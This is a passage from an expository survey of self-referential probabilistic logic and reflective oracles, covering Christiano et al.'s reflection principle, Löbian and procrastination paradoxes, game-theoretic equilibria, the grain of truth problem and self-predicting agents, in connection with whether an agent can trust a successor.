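| Assertibility | The step from As(φ) to φ, and excluded middle for sentences containing As | All its theorems are assertible, and so is its consistency | It can never rule out that ⊥ is assertible, and delegation needs nonstandard numbers |
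| Grounded arithmetic | Excluded middle | For each theorem, that the theorem is true | The ordinary meaning of "for all" |
| Self-verifying arithmetic | The claim that products always exist and, in the tableau systems, the use of lemmas | It is consistent, for a restricted kind of proof | Much ordinary mathematics, and trust in its own proofs |
| Selector proofs | The demand that consistency be a single sentence | For each number, a proof that it codes no proof of ⊥ | The general conclusion about proofs not yet found |
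| Löb-safe logic | The principle that an agent knows what it knows and believes that it believes | That what it knows is true, which leads to a contradiction once self-reference is possible | Introspection, and any general trust in its own beliefs or a copy's |

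## Can a system hold probabilities about its own sentences without contradiction?

Ahrenbach's agents either believe a sentence or do not. A system could instead give each sentence a probability, so a liar sentence could have a probability between 0 and 1. Paul Christiano brought this idea to a MIRI workshop, and he, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed it in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They proved that a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities of all its own sentences if the system is allowed an infinitely small error about those probabilities. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* compares this with languages in which some sentences are neither true nor false, as in Kripke's construction. Those languages have no predicate for "undefined", and many sentences of interest can turn out undefined along with the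 paradoxical ones.

### Coherent probabilities

Let ℙ be a function that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. It is coherent, relative to a theory T, if it meets three conditions:

- Every theorem of T has probability 1.
- Sentences that T proves equivalent have the same probability.
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ.

It follows that ℙ(φ) and ℙ(¬φ) add up to 1, so any sentence that T refutes has probability 0.

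Coherent assignments correspond to probability distributions over models of T. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains how to construct such a distribution from a coherent assignment. The procedure goes through all sentences in a fixed order and adds either the sentence or its negation at random, using the sentence's probability given those already added. The result is a complete and consistent theory, which contains φ with probability ℙ(φ). Every such theory has a model, so ℙ(φ) is the probability that φ holds in a model drawn from this distribution. For example, Con(PA) holds in some models of PA and fails in others, so a coherent assignment for PA can give it any probability.

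### The reflection principle

We add a symbol P to the language, so that P(⌜φ⌝) is a term for the probability of φ. The outlined ℙ still stands for the actual assignment, which we describe from outside the language. We say the system is certain of φ when ℙ(φ) = 1.

No coherent assignment satisfies the ideal principle that ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a and b if and only if the system is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) does. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. If ℙ(G) were below 1, the system would be certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1. It would then be certain of G, so ℙ(G) would be 1, a contradiction. But if ℙ(G) is 1, the system is certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1, and the "if" direction of the principle implies that ℙ(G) is below 1.

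The 2013 paper keeps only the other direction. For every sentence φ, including those that contain P, and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

This also yields a kind of converse. If the system assigns positive probability to a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise ℙ(φ) would be below a or above b, and the system would assign probability 1 to the same inequality for P(⌜φ⌝).

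Consider a sentence H equivalent to P(⌜H⌝) < ½, so that H puts its own probability below one half.

1. If ℙ(H) were less than ½, the system would be certain that P(⌜H⌝) < ½. It would then be certain of H, so ℙ(H) would be 1.
2. If ℙ(H) were more than ½, the system would be certain that P(⌜H⌝) > ½. It would then be certain of ¬H, so ℙ(H) would be 0.
3. So ℙ(H) is exactly ½.

The system assigns probability 1 to P(⌜H⌝) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower interval around ½. But H is equivalent to P(⌜H⌝) < ½, so the system assigns probability ½ to the value being below ½ and probability ½ to its being ½ or more.

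This is why the inequalities must be strict. If the principle also held with ≤ in place of <, we could take a = b = ½. The system would then be certain that P(⌜H⌝) is exactly ½, so it would be certain that H is false, and ℙ(H) would be 0. In the discussion under the online announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano calls the limitation modest and compares it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers.

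The error remains, however. In any model where H holds, P(⌜H⌝) is below ½, but in almost all of these models the gap is smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n, so they are nonstandard. A reader of the announcement showed that almost all the models are nonstandard, whether or not H holds, using a sentence K equivalent to P(⌜K⌝) = 0. If ℙ(K) were positive, the system would assign probability 1 to P(⌜K⌝) being positive and therefore probability 0 to K, which is a contradiction. So ℙ(K) is 0, and the system assigns probability 1 to P(⌜K⌝) being positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

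### Why such an assignment exists

The proof looks for an assignment that describes itself correctly.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments for the extended language. Each assignment is a point with infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence. A is convex, since any average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is also compact, so every sequence of points in A has a subsequence that converges to a point in A.
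2. For each ℙ in A, list all the sentences a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b that are true when P stands for ℙ. Let f(ℙ) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to every sentence on the list. This set is not empty, because the axioms of T do not mention P. We can therefore take a model of T and let P stand for ℙ in it.
3. Find an assignment ℙ that belongs to f(ℙ). It is certain of every sentence on its own list, which is exactly the reflection principle.

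The last step uses Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem, in the infinite-dimensional version by Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan, which applies to sets like A. If a map f sends each point of A to a nonempty convex subset of A, and the graph of f contains all its limit points, then some point ℙ belongs to f(ℙ).

The strict inequalities matter here too. Suppose assignments ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … converge to ℙ and ℚ₁, ℚ₂, … converge to ℚ, with each ℚₙ in f(ℙₙ). If ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does ℙₙ(φ) for all large enough n. Each of these ℚₙ assigns probability 1 to a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, and so does their limit ℚ. If the list also contained sentences with ≤, this argument would fail, because ℙ(φ) could equal a while every ℙₙ(φ) was slightly below it.

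The sentence H gives a one-dimensional picture of the theorem. Draw a square whose horizontal axis shows a supposed value x for P(⌜H⌝), and whose vertical axis shows the probabilities that a system certain of the corresponding list can give H. To the left of ½, H is certainly true, so the graph runs along the top of the square at height 1. To the right of ½, it runs along the bottom at height 0. A fixed point is a place where the graph meets the diagonal x = y, and these two lines jump over it. At x = ½, though, the list contains only open intervals around ½, which leave H undecided. Every height from 0 to 1 is therefore possible, and this vertical segment crosses the diagonal at ½. (Reflective oracles use the same freedom when they answer at random.)

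For a sentence S equivalent to P(⌜S⌝) > ½, the step goes up instead of down, so the graph meets the diagonal at 0, ½ and 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) points out that reflection rules out all other values for P(⌜S⌝) but does not obviously single out one of these three. By contrast, Löb's theorem shows that Henkin's similar sentence about provability is a theorem.

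Kakutani's theorem states that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding one, and no other proof could supply an algorithm. Suppose a program always halted, giving a number above ½ to every theorem of PA and a number below ½ to every sentence that PA refutes. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the program gives D at most ½". Since the program halts on D, PA can verify its output. If the output is at most ½, PA proves D, so the output should have been above ½. If it is above ½, PA refutes D, so the output should have been below ½. A computable system can at best approach suitable values over time, as logical inductors do for sentences like H, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

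### A principle that the system must disbelieve

The system satisfies the reflection principle, and it is certain of each sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b that the principle supplies. It would be useful for it to believe the principle itself, stated with P throughout:

for all φ, a and b, if a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, then P(⌜a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b⌝) = 1.

The sentence G, equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, rules this out. We saw that ℙ(G) must be 1, so the system also assigns probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. Given P(⌜G⌝) < 1, the displayed principle would require P to assign probability 1 to the sentence "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". If P were also coherent, it would assign probability 1 to the equivalent sentence G, which contradicts P(⌜G⌝) < 1. The system therefore assigns probability 0 to the claim that P is coherent and satisfies the principle, although this claim is true of ℙ.

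*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents this impossibility result and explains why even a small positive probability would have been valuable. The system could have supposed the principle true, drawn conclusions and repeated the process to gain more trust in itself. An assignment can be certain of its own coherence and still satisfy the reflection principle from outside, so the combination causes the problem. In discussion, one participant recalled a proof by Christiano that a general principle with a small enough error allowance is also impossible. Christiano sketched the idea but said someone should check it more carefully.

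### Löb's theorem with probabilities

For individual sentences, the system trusts itself further than Löb's theorem lets T trust its own proofs. Since ℙ(⊥) = 0, reflection makes the system assign probability 1 to P(⌜⊥⌝) < ½, and therefore also to "if P(⌜⊥⌝) ≥ ½, then ⊥". This is a probabilistic counterpart of Con(T), which T cannot prove if it is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore fails when "is provable" is replaced with "has probability at least ½" and "proves" with "assigns probability 1 to", because it would then give ⊥ probability 1.

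*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* identifies the step where Löb's proof fails. For any sentence θ, let L be a sentence equivalent to "if P(⌜L⌝) > 0, then P(⌜θ⌝) = 1".

1. Suppose that ℙ(L) > 0. By reflection, the system is certain that P(⌜L⌝) > 0.
2. L and P(⌜L⌝) > 0 then hold together with positive probability, and together they imply P(⌜θ⌝) = 1.
3. The system therefore gives positive probability to P(⌜θ⌝) = 1, so ℙ(θ) really is 1, by the converse for closed intervals.

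So if ℙ(L) > 0, then ℙ(θ) = 1. This is L with ℙ in place of P. The next step in Löb's proof would be to infer L, but that step fails here because L is equivalent to "P(⌜L⌝) = 0 or P(⌜θ⌝) = 1", and reflection makes the system certain only of strict inequalities. If ℙ(θ) is below 1, the system assigns L probability 0 even though L describes ℙ correctly.

The contradiction would return even if a system had exact knowledge only of its own certainties. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a minimal set of axioms for a probability predicate that also applies to sentences containing it. Adding the principle "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1" makes these axioms inconsistent. Probability 1 already obeys D1 and D2, and the new principle is D3. Löb's theorem then applies, so a theory that denies that ⊥ has probability 1 proves ⊥.

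Payor's lemma looked more promising because it does not need D3. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* interprets □ as "has probability greater than c", for a fixed c between 0 and 1. D2 fails under this interpretation. If c is 0.9, and φ → ψ and φ both have probability above 0.9, it follows only that ψ has probability above 0.8. But the proof of Payor's lemma uses D2 only to get from □x to □(□x → x). Since x implies □x → x, it is enough for this step that T proves φ is at most as probable as ψ whenever T ⊢ φ → ψ.

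The lemma therefore holds in any theory that proves this for each such pair and proves that each of its theorems has probability 1. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* leaves open whether these rules are consistent together with the usual laws of probability. They seem to be, because the theory FS is consistent and obeys all of them if we give a sentence probability 1 when FS's truth predicate applies to it and 0 otherwise. But this probability is just a truth predicate, with no degrees of belief between 0 and 1.

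*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues that the 2013 logic satisfies the rules the lemma needs. A commenter disputes the assumption that certainty in that logic corresponds to provability, because G has probability 1 but is neither provable nor true of ℙ. The post's author later called its framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its intuitions.

### Acting on a successor's probabilities

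In the puzzle of the two registers, a parent that used only T could not rule out that its successor would prove that 3 and 5 are a correct pair. Suppose instead that both agents use ℙ, and that the successor writes a pair only if the probability that it is correct exceeds ½. T refutes the claim that 3 and 5 are correct, so the claim has probability 0, and the parent is certain that this probability is below ½. The parent can therefore be certain that the successor will not write 3 and 5. Likewise, for any finite set of wrong pairs, the parent can be certain that the successor will write none of them.

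A parent usually has to approve a successor that chooses among infinitely many possible plans, so it needs a general statement that any plan the successor rates highly is likely to be safe. Reflection makes the parent certain of this for each plan separately, but the general statement doesn't follow, because in a nonstandard model it can fail even when every ordinary case holds.

The parent also cannot always adopt the successor's probabilities when it learns them. If it learns that P(⌜H⌝) is at least ½, it should give H probability 0, because H is then false by definition.

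The procrastination paradox also returns. Fallenstein wrote a short report on it, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic", which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions. In a simple version, at each moment n, an agent presses a button unless it is certain that someone will press it later. Let Eₙ be the sentence "someone presses the button after moment n".

1. Suppose that ℙ(Eₙ) is below 1. Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ, so ℙ(Eₙ₊₁) is below 1 as well.
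2. By reflection, the system is certain that P(⌜Eₙ₊₁⌝) < 1. It is therefore certain that the agent at moment n+1 will press the button.
3. So ℙ(Eₙ) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

ℙ(Eₙ) is therefore exactly 1 for every n, and because actual agents act on ℙ, none of them ever presses the button. The system is still certain that someone will, because in its models either some agent's probability is below 1 by an infinitely small amount or someone presses the button at a nonstandard time.

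A reader of the announcement also found a problem with decisions. Let G′ be equivalent to P(⌜G′⌝) < 0.1, which gives it probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 dollars if G′ is false and nothing if it is true, so it is worth 9 dollars on average. Option B always pays 5 dollars. Some assignments that satisfy the reflection principle give probability 1 to the agent choosing B, and give G′ a probability above 1/2 conditional on the agent choosing A, which makes A worth less than 5 dollars. An agent using these conditional probabilities chooses B, which confirms the assignment. The reflection principle does not prevent this because it constrains probabilities conditional on an action of probability 0 too weakly.

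The announcement says that the result does not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

### Gaps, gluts and ranges

Another commenter objected that a one-directional principle was nothing new, since many theories of truth already keep only one half of Tarski's biconditional. A theory that keeps φ → Tr(⌜φ⌝) can count both a sentence and its negation as true, which logicians call a glut. A theory that keeps Tr(⌜φ⌝) → φ can leave gaps, where neither counts as true. To the commenter, the new principle looked like a glut theory with no converse, and they asked whether making the system certain of every statement about its probabilities would trivially satisfy it.

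Christiano replied that coherence prevents this, because the system cannot be certain both that P(⌜φ⌝) is below a and that it is above a. He also pointed to the converse for closed intervals. The commenter accepted the answer but still saw a glut, because the system asserts more strict inequalities than are true. For example, it is certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1, although that is false of ℙ. A respondent agreed that there is an infinitely small glut or gap, and added that the system asserts fewer non-strict inequalities than are true. For example, it is uncertain whether P(⌜H⌝) ≥ ½, although that is true of ℙ. The approach resembles older theories, but those theories do not offer arbitrarily close numerical approximations.

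Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) accepts much larger gaps, so it does not need infinitely small errors. The construction extends Kripke's theory of truth to a set of possible worlds, each with a probability distribution over the worlds. Sentences that do not mention probability are true or false at each world from the start. At later stages, "φ has probability greater than r" becomes true at a world once the worlds where φ is already true have total probability above r. It becomes false once the worlds where φ is already false have total probability at least 1 − r.

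On this account, H never becomes true or false at any world, so its probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Other sentences have narrower ranges. For example, "H, or the fair coin landed heads" is true whenever the coin lands heads, even though H has no truth value, so its probability lies between ½ and 1.

Campbell-Moore also uses a truth predicate to restate the principle that agents know their own probabilities. In the new version, if it is true that φ has probability at least r, then the agent is certain that this is true. Claims such as "H has probability at least ½" never become true, so the principle does not apply to them and the contradiction does not arise.

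Michael Caie drew a more radical conclusion in "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), arguing that a rational agent's credences, or degrees of belief, must sometimes break the laws of probability. In one argument, he measures the inaccuracy of credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Suppose that H is true if and only if the agent's credence in H is below ½. A coherent agent with credence x in H has credence 1 − x in ¬H. If x is at least ½, H is false and the total error for H and ¬H is 2x². If x is less than ½, H is true and the total is 2(1 − x)². The lowest total is ½, when x is ½. An agent with credence ½ in H and credence 1 in ¬H is incoherent, but its total error is only ¼.

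This way of comparing agents is questionable because changing the credence in H also changes whether H is true, so an agent can score well by changing the facts to fit its credences. In a 2015 reply to Caie, Campbell-Moore argued that the criterion can also require agents to be wrong about their own credences, and that its demands depend on how one measures error. The two sides agree that coherence and exact self-knowledge conflict over H. Caie's incoherent agent is correctly certain that its credence in H is at least ½, while the system in the 2013 paper stays coherent by giving that claim only probability ½.

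## What do reflective oracles make consistent, and what do they leave out?

The 2013 system assigns probabilities to sentences. An agent that acts among other agents also needs to predict what programs will do, and this leads to similar paradoxes. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each can read the other's source code. If each could predict the other, the first would make the same choice as the second, while the second would make the opposite choice from the first, which is impossible.

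If two programs playing a game each run the other to see what it will do, both go into an infinite loop, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles*. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts, would let a player predict ordinary programs but not an opponent that uses the same device.

A single program can cause the same problem. Any deterministic method of predicting programs' outputs is wrong about a program that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of what is predicted, like the candidate that defeats the gate in *The Self-Improvement Problem*.

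### Two conditions on an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by predicting probabilities and letting the predictor answer some questions at random. Their programs can toss coins and can call an oracle O. A call O(M, p) names a program M and a rational number p from 0 to 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The reply is 1 for yes or 0 for no. M may call O too. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every p and every M that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1:

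- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or return one at random. Separate calls are independent, so the same question can get different answers.

Let M be the inverting program, which outputs 1 − O(M, ½). It queries the oracle on whether M is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that O(M, ½) is 1. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

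1. If 1 − q were more than ½, the first condition would make q equal to 1, and 1 − q would be 0.
2. If 1 − q were less than ½, the second condition would make q equal to 0, and 1 − q would be 1.
3. So q is exactly ½.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this call with 0 or 1 with equal probability, much as the 2013 system had to give the sentence H probability ½. The oracle is still correct about M's output probabilities. Because M outputs 1 half the time, the oracle returns 1 for O(M, 0.49) and 0 for O(M, 0.51), but it does not predict M's output on a particular run.

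A program can estimate another program's output probability to any precision by repeatedly halving an interval in this way. But it cannot always establish that the probability is exactly ½, for much the same reason that the 2013 reflection principle needs strict inequalities.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem again. It describes a candidate oracle by two lists of numbers. One list contains query(M, p), the probability that the oracle replies 1 to the call O(M, p). The other contains eval(M), the supposed probability that M outputs 1. If we treat a program that has run for one step as a new program, the lists must satisfy these rules:

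- query(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p. If eval(M) = p, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
- If M halts with output 0 or 1, eval(M) is that output.
- If an ordinary step turns M into N, then eval(M) = eval(N).
- If M tosses a coin, eval(M) is the average of eval for the two programs that can result, weighted by the coin's probabilities. If M calls the oracle, the weights come from query instead.

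Given any pair of lists, the rules determine a set of revised pairs, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some pair belongs to its own set of revisions. Each rule covers only the next step, but induction extends the result to whole runs. For any time limit, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within that limit and at most the probability that it does not output 0 within it. If M is certain to halt, both bounds converge to the probability that M outputs 1 as the time limit grows.

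If M might run forever, the bounds differ, and eval(M) can lie anywhere between them. If M never halts and never calls the oracle, eval(M) can take any value from 0 to 1.

### Players that call the oracle

An agent can use one oracle call to choose between two actions, 1 and 0. A program E simulates the outcome of each action, giving utilities u₁ and u₀ between 0 and 1, and then outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. Averaged over all runs, this probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent takes the action returned by the call O(E, ½).

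The simulation may include other agents of the same design. It does not loop, because each agent makes only one call and acts on the reply.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Let s be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and t the probability that the second does. For the first player, heads wins with probability t and tails with probability 1 − t, so its program E outputs 1 with probability (t − (1 − t) + 1)/2, which is t. The second player wins when the choices differ, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − s. The oracle's two conditions then give:

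- If t > ½, then s = 1. If t < ½, then s = 0.
- If s < ½, then t = 1. If s > ½, then t = 0.

If t were above ½, s would be 1, so t would be 0. If t were below ½, s would be 0, so t would be 1. So t is ½. Then s must be ½ too, since any other value would make t 0 or 1.

Choosing heads or tails with equal probability is the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, meaning that neither player can gain by deviating alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game with finitely many players who use an oracle to maximize expected utility, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the calls they make. Classical game theory needs an explicit list of players, but these agents treat an opponent as an ordinary part of the world they simulate. Their randomness in matching pennies comes from the oracle, since they have no instruction to toss a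 coin.

A game can have several equilibria, and for each one there is a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and both win if their choices match. One reflective oracle makes both choose heads, another makes both choose tails, and a third makes both choose at random. The definition of a reflective oracle does not favour any of these over the others.

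### The grain of truth problem

These players know the game and each other's source code. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the game but have to learn how their opponents behave. They proved in 1993 that if Bayesian players repeat such a game and each gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small (a "grain of truth"), their play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating.

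The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Small examples are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One small class for this game contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. It also contains the strategy that stops cooperating only if the opponent defects. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies has a best response in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, observe that the class loses this property if it also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

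Adding the missing best response to the class changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best responses, and the new ones may again be missing. A large enough class has to be a fixed point of this process.

Leike and colleagues list all the programs that can toss coins and query one fixed reflective oracle. A list of ordinary programs would include some that never halt, and no program can remove exactly those. The oracle makes removing them unnecessary, because it assigns the probability of never halting to one output or the other. Every program on the list then defines a proper probability distribution.

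A Bayesian player averages over the whole list using prior weights. A program with the oracle can do this averaging, so the player's predictions belong to the class. The best response to those predictions is also in the class. If later rewards count for less, a program can estimate the value of each action to any precision. Estimates cannot settle an exact tie, so the program makes its final choice with an oracle call, as in matching pennies. A random reply does no harm when two actions are tied.

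The class therefore contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian players who consider the whole class. John Nachbar's theorem, one of the earlier impossibility theorems that seem to conflict with this, does not apply to the oracle class. It assumes roughly that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions to which the random one gives substantial probability. One strategy in the oracle class violates this assumption by inverting, in round t, the oracle's reply about what the tth program would do, so no deterministic strategy among those programs can always choose actions that this one might take.

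Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility theorem by adding a small random real number to each reward. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. The oracle class does not allow arbitrary perturbations of this kind, because it contains only countably many programs. Convergence in matching pennies still relies on exact ties, which are possible because the oracle's treatment of programs that do not halt can adjust the players' beliefs until two actions have exactly the same value.

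### Known games, unknown games and self-prediction

Leike and colleagues stated that their class immediately gave Kalai and Lehrer's result for repeated games if all players knew the others were Bayesian. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) found in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper had neither proved this nor constructed the necessary class of strategies. They also showed that players do not need to know the others are Bayesian.

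The proof constructs a strategy ζ (zeta) that dominates the class, meaning that for each strategy in the class, ζ gives every sequence of actions at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that strategy gives it. The program for ζ reads its own source code and uses the oracle to find the probabilities it will end up with. If each player in a known repeated game uses ζ to predict every opponent and plays a best response, their play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

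When Bayesian players do not know the game, their play may never approach an equilibrium, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they include the truth as a possibility. Leike and colleagues describe two such players in repeated matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could do better, but it never departs from its routine because it is almost certain that doing so would bring zero reward forever. The first player has a similar belief, and their play never approaches an equilibrium.

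Thompson sampling avoids this by making players explore. Each player occasionally draws a possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. If all players do this with suitable priors over the oracle class, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players do not need to know at the start that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues also require that the prior's weights sum to 1 and that a program with the oracle can estimate them, since otherwise the random draw might fail.

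The same class allows an agent to predict itself. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. It predicts them using a weighted average of possible strategies, then takes the action with the best expected result given that prediction. Catt and colleagues assumed in their analysis that the agent's actual strategy was one of those it considered, but they gave no class of strategies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it holds for the oracle class.

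Such an agent can have consistent beliefs about its own later behaviour, but this does not guarantee that it will behave well. The argument that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as a planning agent needs a further condition on what happens after actions Self-AIXI would not normally take. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) show in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the standard weighted averages over all programs, in which shorter programs get more weight.

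### Computable in the limit

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could compute, to within ⅓, the probability that the oracle returns 1 on any call. Let M be a program that computes this estimate for the call O(M, ½), without making the call, and outputs 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. M's output is deterministic, so the oracle must return the same value with probability 1. But M always outputs the opposite of the value the oracle returns, which is a contradiction.

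Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A function f is limit-computable if a program can produce, for each input x, an endless series of guesses that converges to f(x). There may be no way to compute how many guesses it takes to get within a given distance of f(x).

Leike and colleagues find a reflective oracle by searching a tree. At level k, a candidate gives reply probabilities for the first k calls on a fixed list, each a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. A program can check a candidate by running the programs named in those calls for k steps. If the candidate passes, the search tries to extend it to the next level, and if no extension passes, the search backtracks. Because each level has finitely many candidates and the existence theorem guarantees an infinite path through the tree, the search returns to each level only finitely many times. Its answers therefore converge to a reflective oracle.

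Most reflective oracles are not limit-computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, because an oracle can treat non-halting programs arbitrarily. There are uncountably many such distributions but only countably many programs to produce the guesses.

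### Outputs, proofs and truth

A program can search for a contradiction in ZFC and output 1 if it finds one. If ZFC is inconsistent, the program will output 1, so the oracle must reply 1 to every call about it with p below 1. If ZFC is consistent, the program never halts, and the oracle may give the same replies. A reply of 0 to such a call would therefore show that ZFC is consistent, but a reply of 1 is possible in either case.

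Choosing the calls more cleverly does not remove this difficulty for a limit-computable oracle. If programs with such an oracle could decide which programs halt, they could calculate the limit of the guesses to within ⅓. They could then run the program M that calculates the oracle's reply and outputs the opposite, which is impossible. These programs also cannot decide which sentences PA proves, because an ordinary program halts exactly when PA proves that it halts.

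No program that calls a limit-computable oracle can decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. Arithmetic can define any such oracle, along with the output probabilities of the programs that call it. If one of those programs decided arithmetical truth, arithmetic could define its own truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem.

A reflective oracle therefore does not supply the missing step in the parent's argument, that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Even if the designers added a symbol for the oracle to the parent's theory, with axioms describing the two conditions, Löb's theorem would apply to the extended theory because its axioms would still be checkable.

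In the puzzle of the two registers, the parent can instead write a program that simulates the successor and outputs 1 if the final pair is correct. If this program is certain to halt, the oracle gives the successor's probability of success, and the parent need not trust any proof. But the parent then has little reason to build the successor, because it could use the oracle to find a correct pair itself. These agents have unlimited computing time, so the model leaves out the situation that caused the Löbian obstacle, in which the successor will find plans that the parent cannot.

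The method also fails for some goals without a deadline. To test "the successor never does harm", the parent might write a program that simulates the successor and outputs 1 when harm occurs. If the successor is safe, this program runs forever, and the oracle may report that harm is certain. The learning results avoid this problem through discounting, which lets a long enough finite simulation determine a strategy's value to any required precision.

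### Sharing an oracle

All these results assume that the agents call the same oracle. In the earlier game, where both players win by choosing the same side, one player might use an oracle under which both would choose heads, while the other uses an oracle under which both would choose tails. Each player is then certain that they will match, but they never do. Both oracles are reflective, but neither correctly describes a player that uses the other.

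Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and say it is hard to justify. They find it more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, since the agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world. They also suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture. A parent could pass its oracle on to its successors, or in practice its approximation of the oracle, since limited agents have to approximate. This doesn't help with a successor that uses a different approximation.

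### Prediction that includes the predictor

Meulemans and colleagues extend self-prediction to agents that predict their actions and observations together, as the output of a single program for the whole universe. Information about an agent's own choice can then change its beliefs about other agents. When two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once, the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues both defect, because each holds the other player's choice fixed while comparing its own actions. But an agent that recognises its copy can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so can choose to cooperate.

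The paper adapts reflective oracles to this setting but criticizes their arbitrary treatment of programs that do not halt. Its alternative is an oracle called the reflective universal inductor. Given a sequence x, a bit b and a number p, it determines whether one predictor, ρ (rho), gives b a probability greater than p of coming next. The predictor ρ is a weighted average over programs that can call the same oracle, and it leaves out the probability that they fail to produce another bit.

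However, all agents that use the inductor must share its prior, whereas agents with an ordinary reflective oracle can have different ones. For each bit, a program must also set a limit on its oracle calls before making any, so agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The objection to ordinary reflective oracles is also not decisive, since Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that predictions based on these oracles still converge to the truth when the real environment is a program that keeps producing output.

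In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) examines what a predictor gains when other hypotheses can use its forecasts. Suppose that in a sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern. An adversary can choose the odd-numbered bits by looking at the predictor's forecasts.

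A predictor built with a reflective oracle does learn this pattern. Its class of hypotheses includes one that copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits and predicts with certainty that each even bit repeats the bit before it, because programs with the oracle can look up those forecasts. The predictor dominates the class, so for some fixed c it gives every sequence at least 1/2ᶜ of the probability that this hypothesis does. The two differ only on even bits. Each time the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of ½ or less, the ratio of its probability for the sequence to the hypothesis's falls by at least half, so this can happen at most c times. The same bound makes the predictor's probability for the correct even bit tend to 1.

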